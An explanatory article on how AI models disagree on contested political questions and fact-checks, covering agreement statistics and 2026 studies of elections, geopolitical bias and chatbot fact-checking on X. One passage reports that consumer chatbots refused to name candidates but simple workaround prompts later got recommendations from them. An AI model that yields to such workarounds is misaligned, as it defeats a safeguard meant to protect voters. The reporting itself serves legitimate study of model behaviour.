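# Disagreement among AI models on contested questions and its effect on shared public understanding

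## What counts as disagreement between AI models, and how is it measured?

Large language models are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and produce new text in reply to a question or an instruction. Companies that build them include OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. Many people now ask products built on these models about politics, health and the news, and the products do not always give the same answer. Measuring how much the answers differ is easier than determining how the differences affect a public that relies on them, and everyday talk about "AI" tends to conflate these two problems.

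### Models, assistants and contested questions

A *model* is the trained system that produces the text. An *assistant* is the product people use on a phone or in a browser. It combines a model with standing instructions from the company, usually web search, and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. Programmers can also send questions to a model through a *developer interface* (API), without going through the assistant.

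Much of the research takes that last route, because a short script can then send thousands of questions under fixed conditions. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) put 24 political issues to nine models, running two on their own computers and reaching the other seven through developer interfaces. Such results describe the models, but a person who types the same question into an assistant may get a different answer because the assistant has searched the web first or has stored something about that person. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, also warn that providers can update the model behind a developer interface without notice, so they give the dates of their queries.

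A *contested question* is one that sizeable parts of the public, or of the experts, answer differently. People disagree for different reasons, and the reason affects how to interpret a difference between two models' answers.

- **Disputes of value.** Should religion play a role in organising social life and politics? No observation could settle this. Two of the nine models that Alali and colleagues tested answered yes and seven answered no, and both answers have reasonable defenders.
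- **Open empirical questions.** Did demands for democracy trigger the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in 2010? Evidence bears on the matter but leaves room for argument. Here the models split five to four, and a reader who got a confident yes or a confident no would have learned nothing of the doubt.
- **Questions settled among experts but not among the public.** Do childhood vaccines cause autism? Large studies have found no link, yet part of the public still believes in one. If two models gave opposite answers to this, one of them would simply be wrong.

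### Shared understanding and two rival claims

*Shared public understanding* means a common set of facts and reference points from which people can argue. It does not require shared opinions. Two neighbours can disagree about the minimum wage while accepting the same figures for current pay and unemployment. Two people may also vote for the same increase but have little in common to reason from, because one believes unemployment is 4 percent and the other believes it is 15 percent.

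The *convergence thesis* holds that AI assistants make people's understanding of the world more alike, because people who once read different newspapers and websites now get similar answers from a few similar systems.

The *fragmentation thesis* holds that when AI assistants differ, groups that use different assistants form different pictures of the world and lose the shared facts they need to argue with each other.

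Both theses are about people, but the statistics below describe only the text that models produce. Even perfect measurements of that text would not show what readers come to believe.

### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it often overstates how closely the models' judgments match. Two models that label nearly everything "true" will agree most of the time, even if their labels are unrelated to the claims.

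*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test of errors in audio models, sets out the version for two raters and two labels:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater used each label as often as it actually did but assigned labels independently of the other rater. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

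Suppose two models each sort 100 claims into true and false, a simplified form of the task in fact-check comparisons such as the one by Lenz Research. Each labels 80 claims true, and they agree on 74. Those totals fix every cell of the table:

| | Model B: true | Model B: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A: true** | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| **Model A: false** | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

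In this example, Models A and B each label 80 of 100 claims true and 20 false, and they agree on 74. By chance, both would say "true" on 0.80 × 0.80 = 64 percent of claims and "false" on 0.20 × 0.20 = 4 percent, for a total of 68 percent agreement. Kappa measures how far the models' agreement goes from chance towards perfect agreement. Here it is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19. The models mostly disagree about which claims are false. Of the 20 claims that Model A called false, Model B called 13 true. If each model had labelled only 50 claims true and they had still agreed on 74, chance agreement would have been 50 percent and kappa would have been 0.48.

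*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from the other end, with disagreement. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, give the formula as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement to expect from random labelling. In the example the models disagree on 26 percent of claims and chance would give about 32 percent, so alpha is 1 − 0.26 / 0.32, again about 0.19. The two statistics coincide here because both models use the labels equally often.

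Krippendorff's alpha is useful in larger studies because it works with any number of raters. On an ordered scale, it can also count the gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" as smaller than the gap between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". It can be calculated when some answers are missing, as when a model refuses a question. But the refusal is then left out of the calculation, even though a user who got a refusal where a friend got a firm answer would call that a difference.

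An alpha below zero points to systematic opposition. By the convention that Marzi and colleagues repeat, 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. Those thresholds come from work in which several people apply one coding scheme to the same material, where a low score means that the coding went wrong. They do not carry over neatly to models answering contested questions, because a low alpha may be the result the researcher set out to find.

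Chance correction can also mislead in the opposite direction when one answer dominates. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators sort 57 clinical trials by whether the trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. The evaluators put nearly all of them under "individuals" and agreed 84 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.04. A set of claims that are almost all true could likewise produce a low kappa for two models that usually agree, so careful studies report raw agreement next to the corrected figure. When questions have right answers, two accurate models can agree simply because both are right, so *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) builds accuracy into the chance baseline.

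### Variation within a single model

All of these formulas take one answer per model per question, but most systems choose their words partly at random, under a setting called temperature, so the same model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Small changes in the question's wording can also change the answer. If Model A answers yes and Model B answers no, a second run might reverse both answers, in which case the apparent disagreement would have been variation within each model.

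Alali and colleagues asked nine models each direct question in three paraphrased versions. Every model reversed its stance between versions on at least one of the 24 issues. GPT-5 did so on one issue, and Mistral-7B, a small model, did so on 11.

Nguyen and Ahmad turned the problem into a ratio. They put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models and separated three quantities: how much a model's answer moved when they repeated an identical prompt (σ_seed), how much it moved across 30 rewordings (σ_prompt), and how far the average answers of the different models lay apart (σ_culture). Their noise-to-signal ratio is

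NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than answers differ between models. Nguyen and Ahmad found this in 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question they could score, or 42 percent, and the highest ratio was 5.56. Small models alone don't account for the result. Nine of the 12 models had at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o also had a ratio above 1 on six of ten questions. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that simply adding the two kinds of noise makes the test strict. When the ratio is above 1, asking each model once can't reliably tell the models apart, but averaging over many answers still could.

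A larger experiment found a similar pattern. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. For every combination of model, language and topic, they requested ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral, then measured where the neutral passages fell on the line between the two argued sides. Differences between the ten neutral prompts given to one model, in one language, on one topic accounted for 88 percent of the variation in where the neutral passages fell. Of the remaining, systematic variation, the prompting language accounted for 62 percent and the choice of model for 12 percent.

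Those figures don't show that models hardly differ, because of two features of the design. The ten prompts differed in genre and in the aspect of the topic they raised, so they varied more than paraphrases would. Each model also supplied its own two poles, so the method cannot detect whether one model's whole range of argument is to the left of another's. The 88 percent does show that a single passage reveals little about a model's usual position.

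Researchers can give a model the same questionnaire several times to see how much its answers vary. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses questionnaires in English, Spanish and French, gives each model the questionnaire four times and judges any shift between languages against the variation between those runs. A gap between two models can be judged the same way.

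### What a political questionnaire picks up

Many things besides a model's political leaning can change its score on a political questionnaire. The most popular questionnaire in this field is the Political Compass Test, a website from 2001 that presents 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one for economic left to right and the other for libertarian to authoritarian.

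In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave this test to eight openly downloadable models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. Instead of using one standard prompt, they drew 300 set-ups for each model, varying the language (14 in all), the wording of the instruction, the symbols that stood for the answers, the order of the options and several other features. They also removed the randomness of text generation by reading the probability the model assigned to each permitted answer.

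Even so, the language of the test often shifted a coordinate by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The phrasing of the instruction and the format of the answers had measurable effects in nearly every model. In a version of the test where the models first wrote out a reply, adding an instruction to accept each statement's premise moved the social score toward the authoritarian end in all 12 model variants, by between 0.59 and 3.12 points. If two models' published scores lie half a point apart and each comes from a single set-up, the gap may therefore be due entirely to how the questions were asked.

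The order of the answer options can make a model appear to hold a political position that it doesn't have. A program that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, which is markedly authoritarian, without processing any of the statements. Debevc and colleagues cancelled this effect by averaging over four arrangements of the options and answer symbols. After averaging, however, random guessing produces a score at the exact centre of the map, and so does a habit of picking by position or by answer symbol. (A model that agreed with every statement, wherever "agree" stood in the list, could still score near an edge.) A score near the centre can therefore mean either that a model is moderate or that its answers reflect no political position. The smallest Gemma model scored close to the centre, and its individual answers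 leaned left or right no more consistently than coin tosses would.

Switching off randomness doesn't solve the problem either. When Debevc and colleagues simulated lower temperatures, the uncertainty reappeared as greater sensitivity to the prompt, and Amayuelas and colleagues found that their 88 percent figure did not change at temperature zero. Averaging over many set-ups works better. The larger Gemma and Qwen models kept a recognisable position throughout, so they do have positions to measure, at least in these two families.

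### Forced choice and free text

The Political Compass Test is a *forced-choice* test, in which the model must pick from fixed options. Because every model gets the same options and the answers need no interpretation, kappa or alpha can be calculated directly. The test shows which option a model favours when it has to choose, but people seldom question an assistant that way, and the format leaves out anything the model would have added, such as a caveat or the case for the other side. Two models could pick opposite options and still write nearly the same balanced paragraph, or pick the same option and give readers quite different facts.

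*Free-text* testing lets the model write a reply and examines it, which comes closer to what a user sees. A judge, usually another model, must label the replies before researchers can count agreement, and the judge makes mistakes. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, checked their judge's labels by hand on a small sample and found 31 of 35 correct for one kind of reply and 28 of 35 for another.

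Their study also shows how much results can differ between the two formats. They showed Google's Gemma-3-12B 2,000 posts by politicians and recorded its stance through five multiple-choice questions, a reply to the politician, and a comment on the quoted post. They kept only the 1,460 cases in which at least four of the five multiple-choice answers matched. Even among these, all three methods gave the same stance in just 48.9 percent, so the model's stance on the same post varied with the method about half the time.

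To find out why, two annotators reviewed 30 of the mismatches, 90 answers in all. The judge had mislabelled only three answers. In 22, the model leaned one way so weakly that it was hard to choose between "support" and "neutral", and in ten it answered a side issue. Five were refusals, all to multiple-choice questions. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a model that refuses a multiple-choice question about a politician's post may still take a side in a written reply.

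## How far do AI models disagree on political questions?

Several teams compared models on political questions in 2026, and their headline results seem to conflict. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what they asked the models to write. Researchers in Sweden asked for essays and social media posts, and found that most models' texts fell near the middle of national politics. The Washington Post asked for 30-word answers and found that most models leaned left. A US research studio asked models to name a single candidate in each of a set of American races, and found that one model backed Republicans and another backed Democrats in nearly every race.

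### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

The largest comparison came before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used 107 policy proposals, 97 of them from popular online quizzes that match voters to parties. It paired each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief, a speech or a LinkedIn post, based on requests real users had typed into chatbots. Each task came in a neutral version, one asking for the case in favour and one asking for the case against. Six models each received the resulting 24,717 prompts and wrote about 148,000 texts in total.

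Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then placed each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", or marked it as a refusal. Bruinsma and colleagues converted the steps into numbers from +2 to −2 and averaged them over the neutral tasks to get each model's position on each proposal. Human coders had not finished checking the labels when the paper appeared, so small differences deserve some caution.

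The paper compares the models in two ways. The correlation measures how similarly two models rank the proposals from most to least supported. The mean absolute difference measures how far apart their positions are on a scale four points wide. Each figure below averages one model's comparisons with the other five.

| Model | Mean correlation | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.823 | 0.236 |
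| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.822 | 0.238 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.807 | 0.257 |
| Mistral Large | 0.786 | 0.256 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 0.773 | 0.426 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.627 | 0.354 |

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral resemble one another closely. GPT ranks the proposals much as they do, but its texts score closer to zero. On 77 of the 107 proposals, at least half of GPT's texts were balanced. Grok ranks the proposals differently and hedges less. Most of its texts were wholly supportive on 50 proposals, compared with two for GPT. GPT and Grok differed more than any other pair, by an average of 0.568 points, or about a seventh of the scale.

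That average hides much larger gaps on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok | Mean of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and education staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
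| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

Of the 107 proposals, the models' texts differed most widely on the duty to report migrants. Grok's texts matched the position of three right-wing parties, while the other models' texts were close to neutral on average. All the models tended to write in favour of the proposals on deportation, burqas and life sentences, Grok more strongly than the others.

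The other five models on average wrote supportive text for both gender proposals, even though a third legal gender would extend legal recognition and repealing the Act would cut it back. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any neutrally worded proposal. Asking a model to write about a proposal seems to make it more likely to argue for it, whatever the proposal's political direction. Some of the models' closeness to the political middle may therefore come from writing in favour of both left-wing and right-wing proposals.

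Bruinsma and colleagues also measured the distance from each model to each of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, though Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's right-wing party. None of the differences between parties remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political ...".

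The models are in the middle only in a weak sense. The parties' positions can only take the values −2, −1, +1 and +2, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced text on everything would be between one and two points from every party. All the distances in the study are in that range, from 1.45 to 1.92. They show that no model closely resembles any party, not that the models agree with a centrist one.

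The models also differ in what they write by default. When the prompt asked for one side, every model mostly argued that side. Depending on the model, 83 to 93 percent of texts argued in favour when asked to, and at least 97 percent argued against when asked to.

### Answers of 30 words

Results were much more lopsided when models gave short answers. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reported a Washington Post test of six models on contested US questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Standing instructions limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The results were fairly stable across five repeats of each question.

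OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that, among the other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab markets as conservative, did so in 50 percent. OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context.

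A post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, tested Anthropic's objection. The post repeated the experiment on two of the models and then removed the constraints one at a time. The last step also dropped "fringe" questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, and kept only those on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one.

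| Set-up | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No standing instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions removed as well | 15.8% | 0% |

One instruction to the models was not to give "the essay" a title. The author suspects that the word "essay" led them to argue one side, though the differences that suggested this were within the margin of error.

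Most of the 80 percent thus came from the format and the choice of questions, but a lean remained. An answer can mention both sides and still favour one, so two newer models rescored the answers for their overall leaning. By that standard, 67.4 percent of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre, although only 10.5 percent were solidly left. Of Claude's answers, 81.1 percent were even-handed and 15.8 percent were centre-left. GPT-5.5 usually presents both sides and usually leans left, and the difference between it and Claude appeared under every method.

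The Post took its questions from a study in which researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth showed answers from 24 models to more than 10,000 Americans. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

### Forced votes

The sharpest disagreement comes from a test that required models to pick a candidate. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models through their developer interfaces whom to vote for in nearly 500 races of the November 2026 US midterm elections. The prompt included the instruction "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." According to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report on the test, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and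 GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. The two models agreed in under 10 percent of races.

Two models that picked independently at those rates would agree about 10 percent of the time (0.92 × 0.03 for joint Republican picks plus 0.08 × 0.97 for joint Democratic ones), so Cohen's kappa is close to zero. Each model had a steady party preference, and the figures contain no evidence that the merits of particular candidates led the two to the same choices. Both models still usually picked their preferred party in districts that leaned heavily the other way, but less often than they did overall. Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones.

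The models also retrieved different sources before answering. Grok's search results included the social network X in 41 percent of answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. GPT's results drew heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT tended to search for candidates' views on healthcare and abortion, while Grok tended to search for their views on immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

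Parikh later reran 30 races with web search switched off. GPT still picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined to choose in five races. Grok declined in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. Grok's Republican preference disappeared without search, so it can't simply be a fixed property of the model.

OpenAI replied that testing through a developer interface with a prompt demanding a recommendation does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, which declines to tell users how to vote. The consumer versions of both products did refuse in Convovo's test, but Parikh said that simple workaround prompts later produced recommendations that largely matched his earlier results. Chatbots also don't always refuse. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the day before the election that chatbots were recommending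 candidates.

In a country with many parties, models can favour some parties over others without consistently favouring the left or the right. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues created fictitious Danish voters from real candidates' answers to a questionnaire and asked models to recommend a party to each. The models recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right disproportionately often, according to *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen news release on the study. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, the liberal party Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

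### Where a test places the centre

The Danish team also had the models answer the candidate questionnaires themselves, in February and March 2026. Their answers placed all of them at the centre or to its left, near the Social Democrats and a smaller party, The Alternative. The centre here is the middle of a map built from statements put to Danish candidates. Other tests use their own scales, whose zero points may not correspond to balanced text.

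*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over a halfway house in the neighbourhood. Each scenario has four stages that apply growing pressure to take a side. Three judge models rated every reply on ten traits, five counted as liberal and five as conservative, and the weighted ratings add up to a score between −100 (right) and +100 (left).

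Seven models scored between about +25 and +39. Grok scored lowest, but the paper gives it three overall scores (−7.8, −17.8 and −22.7). The first does not differ significantly from zero, because Grok's results varied widely between scenarios. Grok's position as the furthest-right model is more certain than its distance from the middle.

As a check, Khetan and Khetan also had the judges score a deliberately balanced reply, which received +15.5. One likely reason is that the scale counts "nuanced pragmatism", the weighing of competing values, as a liberal trait and "moral certainty" as a conservative one, so a model that carefully considers both sides scores as more liberal. Measured from the balanced reply instead of from zero, the seven models' leftward lean shrinks to between 9 and 23 points on a 200-point scale.

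The models also differed more on particular policies than in their scores. Only GPT gave unqualified support to a minimum wage of 25 dollars, while Claude, Grok and one of the two Qwen models opposed it. But all eight models supported letting speakers with extreme views give a talk.

### Disputes between countries

In international disputes, a model may favour the country where its maker is based. There is strong evidence that one Chinese model, DeepSeek, does this on questions about China. Alali and colleagues asked their nine models five questions about Chinese policy, and DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five. The other eight models all took the opposite side on three of the questions, which covered minority rights, Xinjiang and the South China Sea. DeepSeek's position on four of the five questions did not change in response to counterarguments, rewording or a change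 of language.

National interests do not explain every answer in the same study. Models from the same American company, OpenAI, disagreed about whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring. GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered yes, while GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini answered no. GPT-5 also reversed its answer after reading a short counterargument. Mistral-7B, a French model, supported Russia's claim to Crimea, which no French interest would predict.

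On Kashmir, eight of the nine models sided with India over Pakistan overall, and o3-mini took no side. But seven of those eight gave the opposite answer to at least one of three wordings of the question, so a user who asked one of these seven only once could have received either answer.

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler differences by swapping country names. They wrote 61 hypothetical scenarios, such as an attack by one country on another, and gave each model two versions of each that differed only in which country was the aggressor. The model had to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or defend one of the parties. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers and scored their unevenness from 0 to 15, based on wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame.

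Raw scores on this scale need careful interpretation, because rewording a prompt's opening line without swapping any countries produced an average of 2.54 points on the real conflicts and tensions, compared with 3.78 for a swap. Abboud and colleagues so compared the real disputes with control pairs of invented countries and of real countries without recent conflicts. All seven models were more uneven on the real disputes than on the controls, by between 0.50 points for Google's Gemma and 2.11 points for the smaller of two Qwen models from China's Alibaba.

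Both Qwen models did worst on disputes involving China, where their scores were 1.63 and 2.43 points higher than on other real disputes. For the other models, the difference was at most 0.55 points. MiniMax-M2.7 is also Chinese but did not show this pattern, so a model's country of origin alone does not predict it. Part of the unevenness came from models rejecting a scenario as false when one country was the aggressor but accepting it when the roles were reversed. One Qwen model did this in 22 percent of real disputes and the other in 14 percent.

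Across all seven models, the answers more often favoured Ukraine over Russia, India over Pakistan and the United States over China. Some of this may reflect the judge, Claude. In a small subset where Claude could not see the countries' names, the preference for the United States nearly disappeared, but the preference for India remained.

### How the results fit together

The models' ranking changes from one test to another, which suggests that the tests don't simply measure a fixed political position. An OpenAI model wrote the most balanced texts in the Swedish study but gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's test. Grok 4.3, which was included in both, stood out for its conservative texts on Swedish migration, crime and gender issues, yet in the Post's test it gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones.

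Length accounts for part of this, as the LessWrong replication shows, and forced choice goes further by making a slight preference look total. Suppose a model favored the Democrat 55 to 45 in every race. In an essay, it might give the Democrat a little more space, and a grader would probably call the text balanced. If the model had to name one candidate, and its choice involved little randomness, it would name the Democrat every time. Convovo's 97 percent therefore shows how consistently GPT picks one party under those conditions, not how strong its preference is.

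The country studied is also part of the explanation. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier American study with similar writing tasks found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that their own result looks different partly because Swedish politics is generally more left-leaning. Support for publicly funded healthcare marks a text as left-wing in the United States but would hardly do so in Sweden, so the same paragraph from a model could count as partisan in one country and centrist in the other.

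Agreement also depends on whether models are asked to take a side or to describe the sides other people take. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026), nine models placed Middle Eastern parties on scales such as economic left to right. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.86, above the usual threshold for satisfactory agreement. Gara traced about two-thirds of the widest remaining disagreements to interpretation. For instance, when a party had just overthrown a government, the models agreed on the events but differed on whether "the regime" meant the old order or the new one. The study suggests that models differ less in how they describe political positions than in the side they take when told to choose one. Their placements could still be wrong, since models trained on similar text can share mistakes.

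Finally, the findings go out of date quickly, so a statement about "Grok" or "GPT" needs a version number and a date. One of the researchers recalls in *AI's Political Architecture* that American raters judged Grok the most left-wing model in the Stanford and Dartmouth study, which covered models released by late summer 2025. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, which tested seven chatbots with political quizzes, found that the chatbots had generally not changed as Washington's politics shifted, with Grok the one noticeable exception.

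### Which test comes closest to ordinary use

Few people ask a chatbot to choose their candidate. A Pew survey cited in Bot Mutiny found that 8 percent of Americans use chatbots for election information, and most of them want to know where candidates stand on the issues. Convovo's prompt, the Post's 30-word limit and the escalating role-plays in *PoliticsBench* are therefore all far from typical use.

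*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) comes closest to testing everyday use. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, it had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask election questions from their own accounts, with ChatGPT's memory switched on and off. Two judge models found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, which supports OpenAI's reply to Convovo, at least for ChatGPT. The answers could still slant through what they emphasised, and they shifted slightly with the user's own politics. The results are preliminary, and they cover only ChatGPT, so they cannot show how far it differs from Grok or Gemini.

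In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI estimated from a sample of real traffic that under 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The estimate covers all responses, including recipes, homework and computer code, so it is weak evidence of how often political answers are slanted.

Of the tests that compare several models, the Swedish one is closest to ordinary use because its tasks are based on things people had actually asked for. But Bruinsma and colleagues chose the 77 tasks by judgement and don't know how often Swedish voters use each of them. They also sent every prompt through a developer interface as a new conversation, without the history that builds up in a regular user's account. None of these studies tested several assistants on the same political questions in real users' accounts, so how much ordinary answers differ can only be inferred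 from tests of the underlying models.

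## How often do models disagree about facts and news?

If two models disagree about whether a video shows Glasgow or Tel Aviv, at least one of them is wrong. Estimates of how often models disagree about facts seem to vary widely. Grok and the search assistant Perplexity gave matching verdicts on only about half of the social media posts that both had checked, and in another comparison five AI systems split on two-thirds of the claims. Yet several chatbots correctly answered more than 90 percent of questions about the day's news. Part of the gap arises because people tend to send fact-checkers the claims that are hardest to judge. Most of the rest comes from how many models and labels a test uses.

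### Fact-checks on X

Users of the social network X can tag Grok or Perplexity beneath a post to ask whether it is true, and the bot replies in public. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, gathered all 1,671,841 English-language requests of this kind from February to September 2025. The requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after it joined X, according to the news site Indicator, though some people ask it as a joke.

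The two bots agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts they both rated. On 13.6 percent, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. On the remaining third they disagreed less sharply, presumably because one gave a firm verdict and the other a hedged one.

Professional fact-checkers also disagree about such posts, agreeing with one another 64.0 percent of the time on a sample of 100. Grok agreed with them 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent. Both bots did significantly worse than the humans, but the gap of about six to ten points is far smaller than a comparison with perfect agreement would suggest. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites newer figures from the same study that show a smaller gap. On 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, and the three fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time.

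Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok on posts through the developer interface. Those versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and their agreement rate did not differ significantly from the rate at which fact-checkers agreed with one another. The bot that people saw on X was therefore less reliable than a direct test of the model would have suggested.

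Hedged verdicts probably explain much of the mismatch between the two bots. Wack and Warren took 600 of Grok's replies from early 2026, split equally between verdicts of true, false and mixed, and had a Perplexity model judge the same posts. When it reached a judgement, the Perplexity model agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. Combined agreement on those verdicts was about 82 percent, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance (a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.64). The Perplexity model split much more evenly on the posts Grok had rated "mixed", judging 100 accurate and 67 inaccurate.

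People who ask a bot about a post often see no other correction. X also has Community Notes, short corrections by volunteers that appear under a post for everyone who sees it. Users had asked Grok about all 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, but only 968 of those posts carried a visible note.

Users who asked Grok for fact-checks were also much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. This is an early sign of the political sorting that other studies examine more broadly. Both bots, however, were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, so they did not simply favour their own users' side.

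Renault and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans to test whether the bots' fact-checks affect people's beliefs. The fact-checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, so the same verdict could leave them with different beliefs. This split did not appear when the bot was unnamed or identified as Perplexity.

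### Why five models so often include a dissenter

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026), chief executive of the fact-checking company Lenz, gave five AI systems 1,000 recent claims that users had submitted to the company's service. Each system had to label every claim True, Mostly True, Misleading or False. On 672 claims, at least one system disagreed with the majority or there was no majority. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.639, just below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. Lenz has a commercial interest in this result, since it might gain customers if people stopped trusting a single chatbot.

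A figure of 67 percent sounds as if the systems disagree most of the time, but five fairly consistent raters would produce it too. Suppose that each claim has a usual verdict and that each rater departs from it one time in five, independently of the others. The chance that all five give the usual verdict is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.328

so at least one dissents on 1 − 0.328, or about 67 percent of claims. With two such raters the figure would be 36 percent, and with ten it would be 89 percent, although no rater had become any less consistent. Someone who wonders whether a second assistant would give a different answer needs the figure for pairs. In Jordanov's data, the average pair of systems chose the same label for 60 percent of claims.

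The simple model reproduces the headline figure but not the pattern of dissent behind it:

| | Five independent raters | Lenz, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 33% | 33% |
| One dissents | 41% | 22% |
| Two dissent | 20% | 32% |
| No majority | at most 6% | 13% |

Lone dissents were much rarer, and wider splits more common, than they would have been if each system had dissented independently. Disagreement therefore clustered on certain claims. This is partly because two of the five systems were the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, with and without web search, and when one version disagreed with the remaining systems, the other often did too. Even so, adding search changed Gemini's label on a quarter of the claims.

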